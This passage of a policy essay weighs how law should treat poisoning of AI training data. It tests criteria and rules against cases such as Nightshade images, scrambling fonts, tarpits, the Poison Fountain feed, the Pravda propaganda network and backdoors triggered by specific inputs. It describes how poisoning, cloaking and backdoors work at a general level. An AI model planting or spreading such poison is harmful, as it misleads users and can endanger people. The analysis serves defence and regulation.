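Sabotage to prevent a catastrophe might still be justified. Most moral theories would permit someone to corrupt a particular system's data if she had strong evidence that the system was about to kill many people and that corrupting the data would stop it. Poison Fountain's operators are far from that situation, since they don't know which models their documents will reach or what those models will do as a result.

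## Where to draw the line, tested on cases

A court can rarely find out whether a poisoner would stop if every company asked permission, so a law needs tests that outsiders can check. Seven possible tests follow from what is known about the tools. These tests and the five rules applied to the cases below were devised for this comparison. Nobody appears to have proposed the seven tests together as a legal standard, or any of the five rules, although parts of the rules resemble older laws and bills.

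### Seven criteria

Ownership is the simplest criterion. An illustrator can prove with sketches or an earlier copy of the file that the altered picture is hers. Owning the website proves much less, because someone who forwards Poison Fountain's documents controls the site but wrote none of the text. Websites can also change owners. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could have poisoned 0.01% of a large image dataset for about $60 by buying expired web addresses that the dataset still pointed to. The attacker would then have legally owned the sites whose files she altered. A rule based on ownership should therefore refer to the creator's own work, but even that doesn't make the work harmless, as Thomas Germain showed by publishing his hot-dog hoax on his own website.

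A warning matters only if it came before the copying. A website owner can prove this with a dated copy of her notice in a web archive and a log of the crawler's visits. But the name in the log may be false, because whoever runs a crawler chooses its name. Rijo (2026), in *Scanners posing as ClaudeBot hunt credential files from 824 addresses*, reports that scanners used the names of Anthropic's ClaudeBot and 12 other AI crawlers while hunting for files that hold login details. An owner who sees "ClaudeBot" ignore her notice may therefore blame Anthropic for someone else's visit. A warning can also get lost when someone adds the page to a dataset.

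Altered data can be useless, like gibberish; false, like a picture of a dog that teaches a model to draw cats; or triggered, like a backdoor, which changes a model's behavior only when a particular input appears. An inspector can usually tell gibberish from a plausible error by reading it, but is very unlikely to spot a backdoor without knowing the trigger. Poisoners can also make data harder to classify by mixing good material with bad, as Poison Fountain does.

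The inspector can check whether a page misleads people as well as machines by opening it in a browser and comparing it with what a crawler downloads. But a lie shown only to machines can still reach people through a chatbot. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Great AI Manipulation* warns that bad actors can set up websites that show AI systems something different from what people see. A law that excused every page that showed human visitors the truth would also excuse those sites.

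A list of safety-critical subjects could include drug doses, emergency instructions and security code. It would be easy to apply to a page about vaccines, but much harder to apply to a small, general piece of code that might end up in a game or in a hospital's records system. Whoever poisoned that code could always say they expected it to be used in a game.

Intent separates sabotage from self-protection, but the best evidence of intent is usually what people say about themselves. Poison Fountain's operators have announced their intent. An artist who explains on her website why she uses Nightshade also gives a prosecutor evidence that a silent poisoner does not. Relying heavily on intent would therefore punish openness, which makes a protest easier to defend.

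Scale predicts harm badly, although it looks objective because investigators can count pages in a public archive. A tarpit can generate endless pages yet leave only one page of nonsense in a dataset. *A 13-word Reddit comment can trick AI search into recommending scams* (Caswell, 2026) reports research from Cornell in which one short comment was enough to do this. A large operator can also make itself look small by spreading its pages over hundreds of web addresses.

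### Ten cases

| Case | Whose content | Warning to crawlers | Effect on the data | Misleads people directly | Safety-critical | Aim | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloaked portrait | Own work | Optional | False, but only about style | No | No | Protect a style | One portfolio |
| Nightshade image | Own work | Optional | False | No | No | Damage models trained on it | Small unless artists coordinate |
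| Text in Sans AI | Own work | Built into the web version | Useless | No, but shuts out blind readers | Rarely | Keep text out of models | One document at a time |
| Tarpit | Own site, generated text | Sometimes | Useless | Rarely | No | Waste a crawler's time | Endless pages, few archived |
| Gamers Nexus chart | Own work | Unknown | Absurd or false | No | No | Stop free reuse | Some charts |
| Site serving Poison Fountain's feed | Own site, someone else's text | Optional | False | Rarely | Sometimes | Operators want damage, site owners vary | New text at every request |
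| Faulty code in a shared repository | Own project, shared site | Rarely | False | Yes, programmers | Sometimes | Damage models | Easy to automate |
| Invented news on Reddit | Own posts, Reddit's site | Only the group's name | False | Rarely, since most see the joke | Rarely | Mislead chatbots | One post may be enough |
| Hidden backdoor | Either | Optional | Triggered | No | Depends on what it does | Control or damage models | About 250 documents in tests |
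| Pravda network | Republished state media | None, and it invites crawlers | Often false | Yes | No, but much of it concerns a war | Influence answers | Millions of articles |

Text is harder to classify than pictures, as new "anti-AI" fonts show. RMIT, a university in Melbourne, launched one of them, Sans AI, around the start of December 2026. It swaps each letter for a random code that only that document's copy of the font can turn back into the right shape, so readers see ordinary text and a scraper gets nonsense. Sue (2026) reports in *RMIT launches 'Sans AI', a new machine resistant font* that the Australian Writers' Guild has endorsed it. Gach (2026) reports in *New 'Machine Resistant' Font Can't Be Read By AI* that its makers admit a screenshot defeats it. They are aiming at bots that collect pages in bulk.

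In *Sans AI*, the programmer Tom MacWright (2026) took apart a sample of the web version and found a notice, invisible on screen, stating that the author hasn't permitted any AI use and that "Text and data mining rights are reserved". That wording is useful in the European Union, where it may count as a reservation of rights. The notice is also part of the page, so it has a better chance than robots.txt of reaching whoever later uses an archived copy. But MacWright's sample of the social media version has no notice. That version is just a rearrangement of characters with lookalike letters from another alphabet, not a font.

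In The Inclusive Lens' *Sans AI reads fine to AI. It doesn't read at all* (2026), the blind author tested a one-page sample of the font with Apple's screen reader, software that reads text aloud. Two programs reported "content is empty" and a third produced no speech. The AI model Claude, given the same page as an image, read every word. The test shows that a seemingly harmless way of shutting out machines can also shut out people who rely on screen readers. One page can't show how well the font resists bulk scraping, which is its purpose.

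ShieldFont looks similar to Sans AI on screen, but it gives scrapers false text instead of useless text. TechSpot reports that the font, made by a Brazilian studio and a Danish type foundry, swaps whole words instead of scrambling letters. A scraper gets fluent sentences with about a quarter of the words changed. *This free font "poisons" AI* (Foley, 2026) uses the right verb for ShieldFont, while Sans AI is closer to a lock. ShieldFont can also mislead people directly. When The Inclusive Lens opened ShieldFont's demonstration page, the screen reader read the decoy words aloud.

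ShieldFont's makers tried to prevent this. They hide the decoys from screen readers and supply the real words in encrypted form, which the reader's browser unlocks by solving a puzzle that takes several seconds. They still advise against using the font wherever accessibility law applies. A full solution may be impossible, because crawlers can also open text that any screen reader can open. A law could require an accessible copy, but that would remove most of the font's protection.

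The evidence on Gamers Nexus, a YouTube channel that tests computer parts, is thin. A short post on the Polish link-sharing site Wykop, *Czas zatruć AI. Gamers Nexus zastawia pułapki na boty kradnące ich dane*, summarises one of the channel's videos. According to the post, the channel began hiding poisoned data in its hardware charts to stop AI from taking its work for free, and bots now give cookie recipes instead of frame rates.

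If that's accurate, few people will be misled, because a recipe is obviously not a graphics card's speed. A hidden frame rate that was 20% too low would be worse, because a chatbot's user might buy the wrong card and the manufacturer could complain that the channel had spread a false claim about its product. The owner, chart and motive would be the same in both versions, so those criteria can't separate them, but the false frame rate would be harder to spot. Nightshade's cats are easy to defend because, like the recipe, they are obvious errors.

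The Pravda network is a useful test of any rule meant to protect creators, although it has nothing to do with their rights. It consists of roughly 150 websites that published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Most of the articles repeat Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, thinks the network is meant to affect AI models rather than human readers. People do come across it, though. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to its sites in Wikipedia's references and in the notes that X users add to misleading posts.

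Common Crawl held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council. DFRLab concludes that AI training data "has already been compromised". That conclusion is too strong to draw from Pravda alone. Forty thousand pages are about 0.002% of the roughly two billion in a single monthly crawl, and developers filter what they take from the archive.

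DFRLab tested whether Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, would continue an article word for word when given its first sentence. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before most Pravda articles were published. It reproduced an article by the Russian broadcaster RT that Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times in 2023, but nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. So some propaganda gets into the model, but you can't tell which from the number of archived pages. Articles from a pro-Chinese network didn't get in because its pages load their text with a script that Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run, so the text was never archived.

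The warning is the criterion that best separates Pravda from an aggrieved illustrator. Pravda's sites give crawlers a directory of their pages to make copying easier, while an illustrator who posts a "no AI training" notice is asking crawlers to stay away. A propagandist could copy her notice to gain the same legal protection, but companies that obey notices would then skip the pages he wants them to scrape. Poison Fountain's operators also want to be scraped, so a notice would work against them too. It would leave them able to poison only the crawlers that ignore notices, and the companies running those crawlers have the weakest grounds for complaint.

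A warning isn't always enough, however. A programmer could put a notice on her site and publish a drug-dose calculator with a deliberate error. She would meet the ownership and warning tests but fail the safety test, which should take priority here because the injured patient never saw the notice. Ownership also conflicts with scale. A tarpit's owner may do little harm by serving a million pages, but could do a lot by putting a backdoor in 250 documents of her own.

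Reddit's policy forbids AI-generated content that deliberately misleads people about real events, AdNews reports, but Reddit treats r/poisonai, where users post invented news, as satire. That is fair to human readers. One post behind the false story about Trump's death gave the vice president's age as 205 and had Trump hoping for superpowers from a bite. DuckDuckGo's assistant repeated the claim that Trump had died but left out the superpowers. Whether the post counts as a joke or a false report therefore depends on whether the law considers what Reddit users see or what search users see. A ban on the post would also cover a satirical magazine that AI tools misread, which seems a good reason to leave the problem to the search companies.

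### Five rules on the same cases

The rules range from tolerating poisoning to banning it:

- Existing law: no new statute.
- Safe harbour: a creator who alters only her own work, and posts a machine-readable notice first, isn't liable to anyone who trains on it anyway.
- Duty to disclose: anyone who publishes material altered to mislead AI must label it or list its web address in a public register.
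- Narrow ban: nobody may knowingly publish triggered poison, or false safety-critical material meant for AI training.
- General ban: nobody may publish material with the aim that a model learns something wrong.

| Case | Existing law | Safe harbour | Duty to disclose | Narrow ban | General ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloaked portrait | Probably lawful | Protected with notice | Must label | Allowed | Banned unless exempt |
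| Nightshade image | Probably lawful | Protected with notice | Must label | Allowed | Banned |
| Text in Sans AI | Lawful, apart from accessibility duties | Web version protected | Web version already labelled | Allowed | Unclear |
| Tarpit | Some risk | Unclear, since the text is generated | Must list the address | Allowed | Unclear |
| Gamers Nexus chart | Probably lawful | Protected with notice | Must label | Allowed | Banned |
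| Poison Fountain's feed | Riskier, especially for the operators | Not protected | Must list the address | Some documents banned | Banned |
| Faulty code in a repository | Riskier, and breaks many platforms' terms | Not protected without notice | Must label | Banned if it has a security hole | Banned |
| Invented news on Reddit | Mostly lawful | Not protected | Must label | Mostly allowed | Banned unless satire is exempt |
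| Hidden backdoor | Real criminal risk | Protected with notice, unless excluded | Must label | Banned | Banned |
| Pravda network | Out of reach abroad | Not protected | Would ignore the duty | Mostly outside it | Banned but out of reach |

Leaving everything to *existing law* requires no new legislation and avoids a fight over free speech. It also allows laws on other subjects to apply. Sans AI, for example, is more likely to raise problems under disability law than hacking law, because a university or public body that publishes scrambled documents may be excluding people it has a duty to serve. But an illustrator can't be sure that Nightshade is lawful, and a cautious one may give it up unnecessarily. A company or an injured user would have to find the poisoner, prove what she did to a model and show that statutes written for viruses and break-ins cover it.

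The *safe harbour* would make the illustrator's legal position clear and encourage website owners to post notices. The closest precedent is Howard Berman's failed bill of 2002, which withheld protection from copyright owners who caused losses to bystanders. A modern version could copy that limit, so that the company that ignored the notice couldn't sue the illustrator but an injured patient could. In an EU country, the cybercrime directive might prevent this.

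A safe harbour would most harm people who copy pages for good reasons, such as archivists and university researchers, as well as readers who rely on screen readers. The protection could depend on giving them a true copy where possible. It should also exclude backdoors and safety-critical falsehoods, or it would protect the programmer with the faulty dose calculator too.

Anonymous operators are less of a problem for this rule than for the others, because the safe harbour is a defence and anyone who uses it has to come forward and prove that she qualifies. She would need a dated notice, the original work and a copy of what she served. A Poison Fountain subscriber couldn't produce these, because the service generates a new document for every request and she has probably never read any of them. A blogger whose tarpit generates nonsense would have the same difficulty, even though the nonsense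 is fairly harmless. A legislature that wants to protect tarpits should therefore mention them separately.

A *duty to disclose* would help developers most. They could remove every listed address before training, and historians would know which archived pages to distrust. An artist who only wants to be left out of training data might be happy to register, but one who wants to deter companies from ignoring her wishes would lose her deterrent. Delaying disclosure by a year or two would keep some of the deterrent, but models trained in the meantime would already have learned from the poisoned data.

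For text that changes at every request, the register would have to list addresses instead of documents. This is workable, since developers can exclude an address without reading its pages. Compliance with the duty to register is a harder problem, because honest people such as illustrators would register but Pravda's owners wouldn't. A register of artists who oppose AI could also expose them to harassment, so the names behind the entries should stay confidential.

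The *narrow ban* covers cases in which a stranger could get badly hurt, and it still allows cloaks, Nightshade, fonts and tarpits. It would need an exemption for security researchers who plant backdoors in their own test models. It would put little burden on creators, because an illustrator has no reason to publish a false drug dose. The ban is harder to apply to Poison Fountain, because some of its random errors may turn out to be security holes. If the ban covered only people who knew about a particular error, a subscriber could avoid liability by never checking the feed. A better version would also cover anyone who serves a feed knowing that it may contain dangerous errors.

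Prosecutors would need evidence of what a site served to a crawler, perhaps months earlier, and a site that generates new text for each visitor may show them something harmless. Common Crawl's dated copies can help, as can the records of AI companies that store what their crawlers collect. But a company might not want to open its records if they also show that it ignored the site's notice. Backdoors are even harder to prosecute, since the poisoned documents may look ordinary until somebody discovers the trigger. The ban would probably work mainly by deterring identifiable people with reputations to protect, and by giving hosting companies a reason to drop a site after a complaint.

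A *general ban* would send a simple message and spare courts from deciding whether a piece of code is safety-critical. But it would need exceptions for satire, fiction and perhaps cloaking, and US courts might well strike it down as a restriction on speech. It would also hit the wrong people, because Gamers Nexus and an illustrator who signs her pictures would be easy to find, while anonymous operators could move their sites to another country.

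Blocking their web addresses wouldn't solve this either. NewsGuard, quoted in Techdirt's *Automated 'Pravda' Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*, argues that Pravda keeps adding new ones and that its falsehoods appear on other sites anyway. A blocked Poison Fountain address would be just as easy to replace. Among the ten cases, then, a general ban would mostly stop the least harmful poisoning. The best argument for a ban is that it would spare small developers and researchers from Nightshade images, but detectors can give them most of that benefit without making artists into offenders.

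The safe harbour and the narrow ban fit together better than any other pair. The safe harbour protects a creator who warns people and alters only her own work, the ban covers dangerous poison wherever it appears, and existing law can deal with the cases in between. The combination would still do almost nothing about Pravda, so a legislator who wants to stop state propaganda will have to focus on the companies that train on it.

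### Duties on developers

AI companies are easier to find than poisoners, and they can act on poison whether or not anyone knows who made it.

*Honouring signals* is already the law in the European Union, at least for reservations in a proper form. If companies everywhere obeyed notices, most of the excuse for Nightshade, scrambling fonts and tarpits would disappear. Companies would lose some good training text, because the owners who object often have the better text. Zhang and colleagues note that more than 28% of the most actively maintained and important sources in C4, a public training dataset, became fully off limits to AI crawlers between 2023 and 2024. The duty should cover only AI training, not archives or price-comparison tools, to meet Tori Noble's objection on Techdirt. Regulators would also have to deal with forged crawler names, or a careful company could be blamed for a scraper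 that used its name. The duty would not help against Reddit jokes or Pravda, because their authors want to be read.

*Recording provenance* would mean keeping the address, date and a digital fingerprint of every document in a training set. A fingerprint would catch the trick with expired web addresses, because a swapped picture no longer matches the one the dataset's makers first saw. Records also let a developer act on lists that other people compile. In *The Digital Poisoners*, the data engineer Brandizzi used published research to compile a list of 306 web addresses linked to the Pravda network, then searched years of Common Crawl for them. Such a check takes little effort, but it misses a false story once an innocent site has repeated it. The British petition on disclosing training data asks for something related, but to help creators rather than to catch poison.

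DFRLab proposes *checking content* by auditing important archives such as Common Crawl before developers train on them. An audit helps everyone who uses the archive, including small developers who can't afford their own. The danger is that an archive would decide what counts as propaganda and might delete material historians need. Labels would be better than deletion, since developers could leave out the labelled pages while historians could still read them.

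Requiring AI developers to check every page for truth would be too demanding, and the expense would favour the largest companies. A more reasonable duty would grow with the risk. A company selling a medical assistant would have to check the assistant's answers against established facts, while a hobbyist building an image model would have no such duty. This would protect patients from honest mistakes in the training data as well as from poisoned pages.
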